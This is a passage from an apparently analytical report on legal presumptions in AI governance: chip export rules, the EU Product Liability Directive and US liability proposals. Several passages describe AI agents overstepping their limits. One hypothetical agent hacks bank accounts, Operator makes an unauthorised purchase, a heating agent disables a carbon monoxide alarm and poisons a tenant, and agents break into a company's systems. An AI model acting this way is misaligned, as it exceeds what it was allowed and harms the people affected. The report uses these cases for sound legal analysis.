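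If the die measured 250 square millimetres, the same calculation would give 32.5 billion transistors, over the limit of 30 billion. But few designs fill the silicon as tightly as the process allows, so the rule lets the foundry use standard design software to estimate the actual count from the chip's layout file. If that estimate is 24 billion, the chip passes. If the customer wants two of the smaller dies in one package, the combined estimate is 52 billion, and a closer count probably won't bring it below 30 billion. The foundry must then treat the product as controlled, even if it is useless for AI. The same happens if the customer insists on a packaging company that the bureau has not approved, because nobody the bureau trusts will have counted the transistors in the finished product.

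### Why the bureau chose facts a foundry can check

The bureau wanted "verifiable technical metrics". A foundry knows which process it is using and can get the transistor count from the packaging company. Neither fact measures how well a chip runs AI, so both are less closely related to the danger than performance is. The bureau accepted some loss of accuracy because a customer cannot easily falsify these facts. That seems reasonable when the alternative is a more relevant number from someone with a motive to lie.

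Hay and Spier's formula would probably put the burden on the designer, which can document a chip's performance more cheaply than anyone else. But the formula accounts only for the cost of evidence, and a dishonest designer can cheaply produce a datasheet that proves nothing. Putting the burden on the foundry avoids this problem. Only a few foundries can make such chips, while the designers are numerous and include shell companies that can disappear. The bureau made a similar argument for requiring foundries to file the quarterly reports. A foundry that needs an attestation also has a reason to refuse contracts that would prevent it from inspecting the chips it makes.

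The required attestation from a qualifying company overcomes the presumption without an official having to weigh it. This suits an industry that ships so many chips, but it leaves no room for other evidence. CSIS points out that a foundry may be unable to export a chip well below the performance limits if it cannot get a reliable attestation. An advanced AI chip could also escape the presumption, although the bureau considered it "very unlikely" that a chip under the transistor limit would be one.

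Foundries seem to have taken the rule seriously. CSIS cites reports that TSMC and others stopped shipping orders for packaging at plants in China, even where the packaging company was on the approved list. But CSIS doubted that the bureau had the capacity to enforce the rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the government to enforce it.

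### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US industry by revenue, accepted the need for controls but thought the presumption covered too much. It asked the bureau to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which are unlikely to be useful for training AI. Small dies can be combined, so a package of four with 8 billion transistors each would have 32 billion. The association anticipated this problem and suggested that, if the bureau was concerned, it could limit the exemption to chips without high-bandwidth memory or equivalent fast connections between dies. With that condition the request looks reasonable, because a presumption against a type of chip mostly produces paperwork if hardly any chips of that type are dangerous.

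The association also wanted exemptions for prototypes and for the test chips that foundries make to check their own processes. Designers often share the cost of a prototype run by putting several designs on one wafer, the disc of silicon from which a foundry cuts dies. A run may yield only a few hundred dies of each design, far too few for a large AI system. The association proposed a limit of 600 dies or 10 wafers per run for each end user, which would stop a customer from passing off a production order as a prototype.

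The association's most telling objection is that the packaging company must attest to a package that doesn't exist yet. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it can send the wafers to be packaged. The packaging company can only attest to what it plans to make, using technical details from the foundry, so the attestation is closer to a forecast than an independent count of transistors. The association proposed dropping the requirement for shipments to an approved packaging company. Little would be lost, because the packaging company faces the same presumption when it sends the finished chips on, and by then it can count the transistors properly.

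The argument over "dummy" transistors is more evenly balanced. Designers add these non-working transistors to keep a chip's surface uniform during manufacture. A chip with 28 billion working transistors and 3 billion dummies might fail the test even though the dummies do no computing. The association wanted the bureau to exclude dummies expressly. That would be fairer but easier to manipulate, because someone would have to decide which transistors work, and the designer knows that best.

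The association's request about subsidiaries is harder to defend. It suggested that when an approved packaging company has a plant in China, the parent company's attestation should be enough. But the rule relies on whoever handles the chip to vouch for it, and a distant head office is poorly placed to do that.

### Changes in 2026

Authorised designers originally had to apply for full approval by 13 April 2026 to keep their status after that date. Less than a week before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. A designer that applies in time keeps its status for 180 days, so one that applies on the last day has until 29 June 2027 to win approval. The bureau's November summary of its next changes to the presumption mentions no further extension.

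The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, removed two of the three routes for some designers, leaving only the trusted-designer route. 이 (2026) explains in a South Korean trade newspaper report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, that a foundry can no longer rely on a transistor count, its own or a packaging company's, if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies if either is in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

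The change is aimed at Chinese investors who set up front companies in South-East Asia and keep each chip's transistor count below the limit, so that foundries in South Korea and Taiwan will make AI chips for them. CSIS's compliance advice had pointed Chinese designers to approved packaging companies outside China for attestations.

The Singaporean designer of the networking chip can no longer rely on the chip's count of 26 billion transistors. Singapore is not among the countries whose companies can become authorised, so either the designer needs individual approval or the foundry needs a licence to ship the chip to the designer.

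The bureau should arguably treat the same transistor count differently depending on who ordered the chip. If a good share of a country's orders come from front companies, any one chip is more likely to be controlled, and a low count may not reduce that probability enough. But this means judging companies rather than chips, and honest companies will suffer for what dishonest ones do. According to 이, the designers that relied on transistor counts were mainly small and medium-sized firms without approved status. These firms are also the least able to withstand a long review in Washington.

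The November rule also settled what happens when a rebuttal fails. In January 2025 the bureau had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The foundry rule relied on that requirement, so a foundry that could not overcome the presumption needed a licence to ship anywhere. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not repeal the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long period of uncertainty about which parts of the rule still applied.

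The bureau has formally withdrawn most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption. Licence requirements again depend on the destination, and now cover the five newly listed countries as well as the earlier ones. A failed rebuttal should therefore matter much less for a chip going to a designer in Germany, for example, than for one going to Malaysia.

### What officials presume when someone applies for a licence

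When a licence is required, the bureau's officials decide whether to grant it by following a review policy, which sets their starting point.

| Review policy | Starting point | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of denial | Refuse | A reason strong enough to justify an exception |
| Case-by-case review | No fixed answer | A convincing case on the particular facts |
| Presumption of approval | Grant | A proper application, unless officials find a problem |

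These policies are presumptions in a looser sense than the one in the foundry rule. Officials presume a decision rather than a fact, and the rules for AI chips do not define how strong a case must be to overcome a presumption of denial. Under all three policies, the exporter also bears the risk of an undecided application, because it cannot ship without a licence. Moving from presumed denial to case-by-case review makes a licence easier to get, but it does not shift the burden to the government.

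A presumption of denial can also keep evidence from the bureau. If companies believe a licence is practically impossible to get, they may not apply, and the bureau learns nothing about the sales they had in mind. A default this harsh may therefore not draw out information as Ayres and Gertner's penalty default does. When the bureau relaxed its policy for some chips in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more willing to apply when they have a reasonable chance of approval.

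### The H200 rule

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it should deny licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. To qualify, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

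The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The bureau still presumes denial for shipments from other countries and for shipments to Chinese companies' operations outside China and Macau. A Chinese company could therefore get case-by-case review of chips for a data centre in Shanghai but would face presumed denial for an identical one in Singapore.

To qualify, the exporter must provide nine certifications. If the application includes neither the certifications nor a commitment to supply them before export, the presumption of denial applies.

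| What the exporter must certify or provide | Main source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| How many of the chips it has shipped to US customers, their full specifications and the reason for any changes to them | The exporter's records |
| That exports will not delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from US users | The exporter's order book and production plans |
| That the computing power sent to China and Macau in the form of this chip will be at most half of what US customers have received | The exporter's records |
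| That the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and that no prohibited party is involved or will get remote access | The customer |
| How the customer will screen its own users | The customer |
| A list of intended remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other places | The customer |
| That a customer renting out computing power will not give prohibited parties access to algorithms trained on the chips, or pass trained model weights to undisclosed users without permission | The customer |
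| How the customer will protect the chips physically | The customer |
| That an independent US laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves | The laboratory |

The laboratory test is the strongest of these. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch but must choose the sample itself. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another. These conditions make it hard to pass off a more powerful chip as an H200.

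But the performance of an H200 is well known, and the main danger is what the buyer does with it. The exporter has to rely on the customer's word about that use, as the right-hand column shows for five of the nine certifications, whereas the foundry rule does not accept a customer's word about a chip. The bureau promises to confirm relevant parts of the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but checking who uses a data centre in China is far harder than testing a chip in Texas.

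The second and third certifications are meant instead to protect American buyers and preserve the US lead in computing power. An exporter that had supplied 600,000 units of a chip to US customers could send up to 300,000 to China. The allowance grows with American sales, regardless of how much computing power in Chinese hands would be dangerous. Without a ceiling based on that danger, total exports could become a threat even if each application looked harmless.

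Money also affected the change of policy. The law firm Baker McKenzie links the rule to President Trump's December 2025 announcement that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and similar chips if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. According to the firm, the easier review appears to be tied to chips whose importer first paid a 25 per cent tariff to bring them into the United States. An agency may reasonably change a default because the benefits of a sale have grown, but the tariff is a poor reason for presuming less danger, since it gives the government a share of the benefit without reducing the risk.

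An exporter that meets all nine conditions still gets only a case-by-case decision. American export law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders cannot easily see which arguments succeed or compare how exporters are treated. The number of applications under the new policy would also be an unreliable guide to how many chips reach China, because licence holders do not have to ship the chips and applications do not cover smuggled ones.

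### Getting the chips, or their use, without a licence

Smugglers were moving H200 chips while the presumption of denial still applied to those chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, which they had exported or tried to export with false shipping papers. A year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang has said that Nvidia complied with the controls.

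Neither statement establishes how much smuggling takes place, but the Texas case shows that any presumption about licences affects only people who apply for one or expect someone to check whether they did. A stricter review policy may make smuggling more profitable by making legal chips scarcer. The foundry presumption is better placed to prevent smuggling because a foundry applies it before the chips exist in quantity, but it cannot help once an approved designer has sold genuine products to a distributor who then diverts them.

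Chinese companies could also legally use controlled chips without importing them, by renting time on them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the bureau decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve a Chinese customer who could not have bought the same chips for use at home.

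The November rule narrows this gap. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to a scandal over which Huang had briefly resigned that month. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies, or others from countries under a US arms embargo, with total processing performance of more than 12 million. That is about 570 chips at the H200 rule's upper limit of 21,000 per chip.

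The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several connected sites. It also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. This exemption may be open to abuse, since the same chips can train a recommender or a general-purpose model, and the data centre may have to rely on the customer to say which it is training.

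The new control depends on what the exporter knows, and the bureau does not presume that a foreign data centre will serve Chinese customers. For the five newly listed countries, however, the bureau requires a licence for advanced chips regardless of who the data centre's customers are, unless the buyer of the chips is a US company or its subsidiary and the exporter reports the sale. The exporter therefore bears the burden of proof where the bureau thinks diversion is most likely, and the government bears it elsewhere.

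### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) nevertheless describes the result as licensing in practice.

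For those 19 days, the models stayed off the market by default. This is harder to call a rebuttable presumption, because none of the chip rules sets out what triggers a presumption against an AI model or how to overcome it. A foundry can look up both for its chip, including which attestation it needs, and an H200 exporter can at least work through nine certifications. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a control on model weights, but the department had already said it would not enforce that rule, and it deleted the control in November.

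The bureau can also impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly. This power may be justified because it lets the bureau act quickly against a danger that no published rule anticipated. But other developers cannot prepare evidence in advance if they don't know what would trigger such an order or what would lift it. Anthropic's models returned after less than three weeks, which shows that the default could be overcome but gives the next developer little idea of how.

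## How the EU Product Liability Directive presumes defects and causes

Product liability law applies when an injured person sues for compensation, whereas the presumptions in the AI Act and in US export controls apply before anyone is hurt. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, rewrites that law for products that go on the EU market or into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

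The original text covered products released after 9 December, and the 1985 directive covers those released before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

### What an injured person has to prove

Manufacturers are liable under the directive even if they took every care. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding whether an AI system is defective must also consider any ability the system has to keep learning after release.

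Suppose an AI system recommends drug doses in a hospital and a patient receives far too much. The patient can find out the dose and the injury, but not how the developer tested the system or what it changed in the last update. Running the software again may prove nothing, because the developer may have updated it since or it may give different answers to the same question. Even a patient who finds a fault has to show that the fault, rather than the illness or a doctor's mistake, caused the injury. According to the law firm CMS, many respondents to a public consultation before the directive saw the burden of proof as an obstacle to making the liability system work.

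Lawmakers kept a burden of proof on claimants because manufacturers are already liable even when they are not at fault. The directive's explanatory recitals call the claimant's burden part of a "fair apportionment of risk". Article 9 helps claimants obtain evidence, and Article 10 lets them win some cases without it.

### Getting evidence from the developer

Under Article 9, a claimant can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, which is much less than proving it. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets by restricting who attends a hearing or allowing redacted documents. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from the claimant that it needs for its defence.

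The court can also require the manufacturer to present evidence in an easily understood form. The recitals extend disclosure to documents that a defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it already holds. In the hospital case, the manufacturer might have to produce a short table of the relevant log entries instead of a raw database.

These are large changes for countries whose courts have had little power to order disclosure. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national progress, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the disclosure duty goes beyond the country's existing rules.

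### When a court presumes a defect or a cause

Article 10 contains five presumptions. The directive gives manufacturers the right to rebut all five but does not describe how, so the responses in the right-hand column are based on the wording of each trigger.

| What sets the presumption going | What the court presumes | How the manufacturer might respond |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Show that it had no such evidence, or prove that the product was safe |
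| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | Disprove the breach, or show that the rule addresses a different risk |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use causes the damage | A defect | Show that the product worked properly, or that nobody could have foreseen such use |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | Show that something else caused the damage |
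| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove the opposite |

The presumption that applies when manufacturers withhold evidence is meant to make them obey disclosure orders, an idea that also appears in American model legislation on AI. The claimant doesn't have to guess what the missing documents contain.

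The presumption that a product is defective if it breaks a safety rule connects the directive to laws such as the AI Act. It applies to a product that lacks legally required logging equipment, even if the missing logs did not themselves hurt anyone. Once the claimant has shown the breach, the presumption is hard to rebut, because a product without the safety that the law requires is defective by definition. A recall does not create a presumption on its own, although a court may take it into account. This limit is sensible because a manufacturer might otherwise hesitate to recall a dangerous product.

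The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A surgical robot that suddenly swings its arm would probably qualify too. Many AI failures are less obvious, because a wrong dose or diagnosis can look reasonable until someone checks it.

To presume causation, courts are to rely mainly on similar cases to decide what damage is typical. This works well for established products, but there may be no similar cases for a new kind of AI system, so it may help little there.

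The last presumption was written with AI in mind. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity and give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Claimants must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but they do not have to prove that difficulty or explain what makes the system hard to understand. They must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

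That last condition makes the presumption odd, because the claimant has to show that a defect is likely before the court presumes that same defect. In effect, the presumption lowers the standard of proof. This helps claimants a lot in countries that normally demand a high degree of probability, but it may make little difference in courts that already accept "more likely than not". Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

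The directive also does not specify a rebuttal standard. If a national court requires only some contrary evidence, a developer with good test results could easily overturn a presumption. If the court requires proof that the product was safe, the developer of a system that nobody fully understands may be unable to provide it.

A manufacturer that fails to rebut a presumption can still avoid liability by proving a separate defence. The most important for AI is the development-risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. A developer's own ignorance of the defect is therefore not enough. Countries may exclude the defence in some circumstances, and Finland plans to keep doing so.

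### A wrong dose after an update

Say the dosing system goes on sale in 2027 and the developer updates it in March 2028. Two days later it recommends 40 units of insulin for a patient who had been getting 10 on similar blood-sugar readings. A nurse gives the dose, and the patient has a seizure that causes lasting injury. The hospital's records of the jump in dose should make the claim plausible, so the court orders the developer to disclose its logs and its tests of the update.

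If the logs show that the update made the software misread the unit of measurement, the patient can prove the defect directly. Dangerously low blood sugar is typical of an insulin overdose, so the court presumes the causal link. The developer could rebut this presumption by showing, for instance, that another drug caused the seizure.

The logs might show instead that the nurse typed a reading of 27 when the meter showed 7. That is strong evidence for the developer but may not settle the case. Foreseeable use includes mistakes caused by a lack of concentration, so the patient could argue that a safe system would have flagged the entry.

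The case is harder if the inputs were correct and nobody can explain the recommendation, but the patient can rely on the presumption for complex cases. The jump after the update makes a defect likely, and similar complaints from other hospitals would strengthen the case. To rebut the presumption, the developer might show that 40 units was a reasonable dose given the information the system had.

The developer can't escape liability by proving that the defect arose only after the product went on sale, because it controlled the update. A doctor's failure to check the dose also doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital.

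If the logs are unavailable, the result depends on why. If the developer has them and refuses to hand them over, the court presumes a defect. The patient still needs a causal link, which the directive presumes only where a defect "has been established" and the damage is typical of it. A court would probably accept a presumed defect as established. But when the court presumes a defect because the developer withheld the logs, it doesn't know what the defect is, so it is hard to say what damage would be typical of it. The court would have to infer that the defect was of a kind that produces wrong doses.

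The presumption for complex cases may not fill that gap either, because it applies "despite the disclosure of evidence". A developer that disclosed nothing could argue that, on a literal reading, this condition had not been met, although it would be perverse for a court to reward a refusal to disclose.

If the developer never kept logs, it has none to disclose, since Article 9 covers only evidence at the developer's disposal. The patient can still benefit from a presumption if a safety rule required logging. Otherwise the patient has to use the presumption for complex cases. The missing logs help show that proof is difficult, but not that a defect is likely.

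### What it pays to record

Some invented figures illustrate how this affects a developer's choices. Suppose the patient's claim is worth €1 million. The patient has a 90 per cent chance of winning if the developer discloses logs that show a fault, and a 10 per cent chance if the logs clear the system. With no logs, the chance is 30 per cent without a presumption and 80 per cent if the court presumes a defect. The presumption doesn't guarantee a win because the developer can still dispute the cause.

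If courts drew no conclusion from a refusal to disclose, a developer with damaging logs would save €600,000 on average by hiding them. The presumption reduces the saving to €100,000 but does not eliminate it, because the court presumes only the defect, while the logs might also prove the cause. A modest fine for disobeying the disclosure order could remove the remaining saving, but the directive leaves such sanctions to national law. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported in August 2026 that Finland's bill rules out using fines to enforce these orders.

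The developer also decides in advance whether to keep logs. The next table gives the average cost of a claim, assuming that logs would show a fault in half of all incidents and that the developer hides any that do.

| Developer's policy | No presumption | Presumption if it withholds evidence | The same, plus a legal duty to keep logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | €200,000 | €450,000 | €450,000 |
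| Keep no logs | €300,000 | €300,000 | €800,000 |

Without a presumption of defect, a developer has a reason to keep logs, because it can use the ones that help its case and hide the ones that hurt it. If courts presume a defect when a developer hides logs, keeping none becomes more attractive. A legal duty to keep logs reverses this, because a developer without them then also faces a presumption of defect. The presumption for withheld evidence therefore works much better alongside a rule on what to record.

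On these figures, keeping logs pays even without a legal duty if they would show a fault in fewer than about 29 per cent of incidents. Developers also need logs to find and repair faults, and a hospital may refuse to buy a system without them. But firms that expect their logs to be damaging are the most tempted to keep none, and courts need those firms' logs most.

The AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems has been postponed, for some systems until August 2028, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). Until then, claimants have to find another logging duty, perhaps in the rules for medical devices.

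A developer could instead overwhelm the claimant with documents. Article 9(6) lets a court order the developer to present the evidence clearly, but the presumption of a defect applies when a defendant fails to disclose evidence under Article 9(1). A developer that handed over ten million unexplained log entries could argue that it had disclosed everything. The claimant might do better to argue that proof remained excessively difficult despite the disclosure.

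National laws will affect how well flooding works. Denmark's bill expressly lets courts order a defendant to create new documents by compiling existing information, according to Inside Privacy. Finland's would let courts control only how existing evidence is presented. An injured person in Finland may therefore have to pay an expert to compile information that a Danish court could order the developer to compile.

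Disclosure may also discourage people from writing things down. Reed Smith warns companies that many EU countries do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure. An engineer who suspects a fault might raise it in a meeting instead of an email, leaving less evidence for the court and for engineers who work on the product later.

### A late start in much of the EU

Each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law by 9 December 2026 because the directive does not apply directly. By about August, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

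Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In Austria, consultation on a ministry draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, an injured person cannot rely directly on the directive's presumptions in a claim against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to add a presumption that the law doesn't contain. The claimant might then have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

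The new rules also exclude products released before 9 December 2026, which remain under the 1985 rules. Software may not stay under the old rules for long, because a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change comes from an update or an AI system's continued learning. An old dosing system could come under the new rules after a large enough update, although the parties may well disagree about what is large enough.

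### The case for and against helping claimants

Businesses expect more lawsuits. *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), points to the new disclosure duties and the lack of a ceiling on liability. The directive bars national laws and contracts from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person, so a developer can't use its terms of service to limit its liability. It also abolishes the €500 deductible for property damage, which makes small claims worthwhile.

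The lack of a ceiling matters more for software than for most products, because one faulty update can reach every customer within hours. The recitals would also let a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. If courts treat copies of the same software version as a series, the first successful claim could make many later ones much easier. Countries must publish final judgments from their appeal and supreme courts, so later claimants should be able to find them.

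Small firms have less money to keep records and fight claims. Januschewsky, who runs a small business in Austria and is about to release an app, thinks the new liability matters more than the AI Act for small companies that build software. The directive helps them somewhat by letting a manufacturer that uses a small supplier's software component agree not to pass the cost of a claim on to the supplier, though the supplier remains liable to the injured person.

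Claimants answer that someone bears the cost of a defective product anyway, and without the presumptions it would often be the person least able to prove what happened. Hay and Spier's formula supports them on disclosure, because the developer can usually retrieve its own logs for far less than a patient would spend reconstructing them. The objection is stronger when neither side can explain what the system did. A presumption then produces no evidence and may make a developer pay for an injury that its product did not cause. But the developer, not the patient, chose to release a system that it cannot explain. The requirement that a defect or causal link be likely also protects developers, provided courts do not treat complexity itself as evidence of a defect.

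### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. National laws already allow such claims, for instance against a company that used an AI system carelessly. The proposal would have made these claims easier to prove, but it would not have introduced liability without fault.

The withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive contained two main presumptions. Under one of them, if a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care. The defendant could rebut this presumption. Orders to preserve evidence, which Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive does not mention, would have helped prevent defendants from deleting logs.

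The other presumption concerned causation. The claimant would have to establish the defendant's fault, either by proving it or through the presumption about withheld evidence, and prove that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. If the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would presume that it had. For example, a claimant who showed that a developer had neglected required testing and that the system gave a harmful answer would not have to trace how the neglect produced the answer. For AI systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

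*Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) says the Commission announced the withdrawal of the proposal in February 2025 and formally withdrew it on 6 October that year. The Commission had said in its 2025 work programme that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the decision as part of a wider drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

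Critics think the withdrawal left people without help in cases that the Product Liability Directive excludes. The directive compensates only natural persons for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover lost money, discrimination or invasions of privacy on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable without fault if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost their savings.

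Reviving the old proposal would only partly solve this. A customer who lost money would still need a national law that compensates such losses, and would still have to show that someone was at fault. The presumptions would help most where a good claim would otherwise fail for lack of evidence.

The summer's break-ins by AI agents exposed another gap. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute said that several members of the European Parliament had pointed to weak protection for people and businesses when AI companies' experiments cause harm. The Product Liability Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company. The directive would also rarely cover a model that its developer was still testing and had not put on the EU market or into service there.

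When the Parliament debated the issue in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, according to Stanciuc. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led the Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But a fine under the AI Act would not compensate a business whose systems an AI agent had damaged during a test.

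## US proposals to presume developers and deployers responsible for harm

The Product Liability Directive will let European courts presume, in some cases, that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. In the United States, a person injured by an AI agent usually has to prove negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that AI developers already owe this duty of care. However, courts have decided few if any cases about the most capable general-purpose models.

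Their article gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to make money, and the agent hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this. The victim can show that the agent behaved badly, but an agent is not a person, so a court cannot find it negligent. The victim has to identify a careless act by someone behind the agent, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files. Courts also tend to reject claims for unforeseeable harm, and a developer can call almost any unexpected act by an agent unforeseeable.

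An AI system may also cause harm without anyone having been careless. Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against unauthorised purchases. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the possibility that reasonable care cannot prevent some accidents. If so, negligence law leaves the victims of those accidents without compensation.

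A hypothetical accident helps to compare the proposals. A developer trains a large model. A software firm fine-tunes it into an agent that runs heating systems, and sells the agent to a property company. The property company installs it in an apartment building and tells it to keep the boiler running. A carbon monoxide alarm keeps shutting the boiler down, so the agent disables the alarm, and a tenant is poisoned. Under ordinary negligence law, the tenant would have to show that the developer was careless in testing the model, the software firm in adapting it, or the property company in supervising it. Each company can blame the other two. If the tenant can prove only that one of them must have been careless, but not which one, the claim will normally fail against all three.

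### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill from July 2026 that any state legislature could adopt. It treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

A developer would stop being the manufacturer if it proved, by a preponderance of the evidence, that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. This works like a presumption of Morgan's type, triggered by having developed the model, though the bill does not call it a presumption. The rebuttal is narrow because routine fine-tuning and prompting do not count as substantial alterations, and neither does any change that the developer should have known its release would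 make possible.

The bill does not presume that the model was defective, so the tenant would have to prove a defect under the state's existing product law, which is less strict than its reputation suggests. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that since 1998 an influential guide for American judges has called for weighing the risks of a product's design against its usefulness, a test closer to negligence than to strict liability. The tenant might therefore need an expert to testify that the developer should have required human approval before an agent could disable a safety device.

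The model bill would require developers to keep logs, test results and incident reports for six years. If a developer failed to produce them in the tenant's lawsuit, the court could draw an adverse inference, meaning it could assume the records would have hurt the developer's case. This is weaker than the EU's presumption for withheld evidence, because the court is free not to draw the inference. But the EU directive does not include a general duty to keep records, as the model bill does.

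| What someone must prove about the poisoning | Who must prove it |
|---|---|
| The model was defective and the defect caused the poisoning | The tenant, perhaps helped by an inference from missing records |
| The software firm substantially altered the model and so caused the poisoning | The developer |
| The software firm's or property company's own conduct also caused it | The tenant, if suing those companies |
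| How much each company should finally pay | The companies, in claims against one another |

The developer will probably blame the software firm's fine-tuning. That argument should fail if the developer advertised the model for controlling equipment, because the developer could have foreseen that someone would train it to run boilers. The argument might succeed if the firm had trained the model to ignore alarms. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer still counts as the manufacturer. The tenant therefore does not have to work out whose training produced the behaviour, which is hard even for the people who did the training.

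Companies that helped cause the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so the tenant could collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose the damages are $2 million, and a court attributes 50 per cent of the responsibility to the developer, 30 per cent to the software firm and 20 per cent to the property company. If the software firm is bankrupt, the other two companies would have to cover its $600,000 share.

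### Presuming that an AI system malfunctioned

Hiller and Sewell's *Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (2025) proposes a rebuttable presumption that judges could adopt without new legislation. It would apply to advanced, opaque AI systems used to make consequential decisions about individuals. The court would presume that the system was flawed or biased, and the developer or vendor would have to explain the system's decisions or otherwise rebut the presumption.

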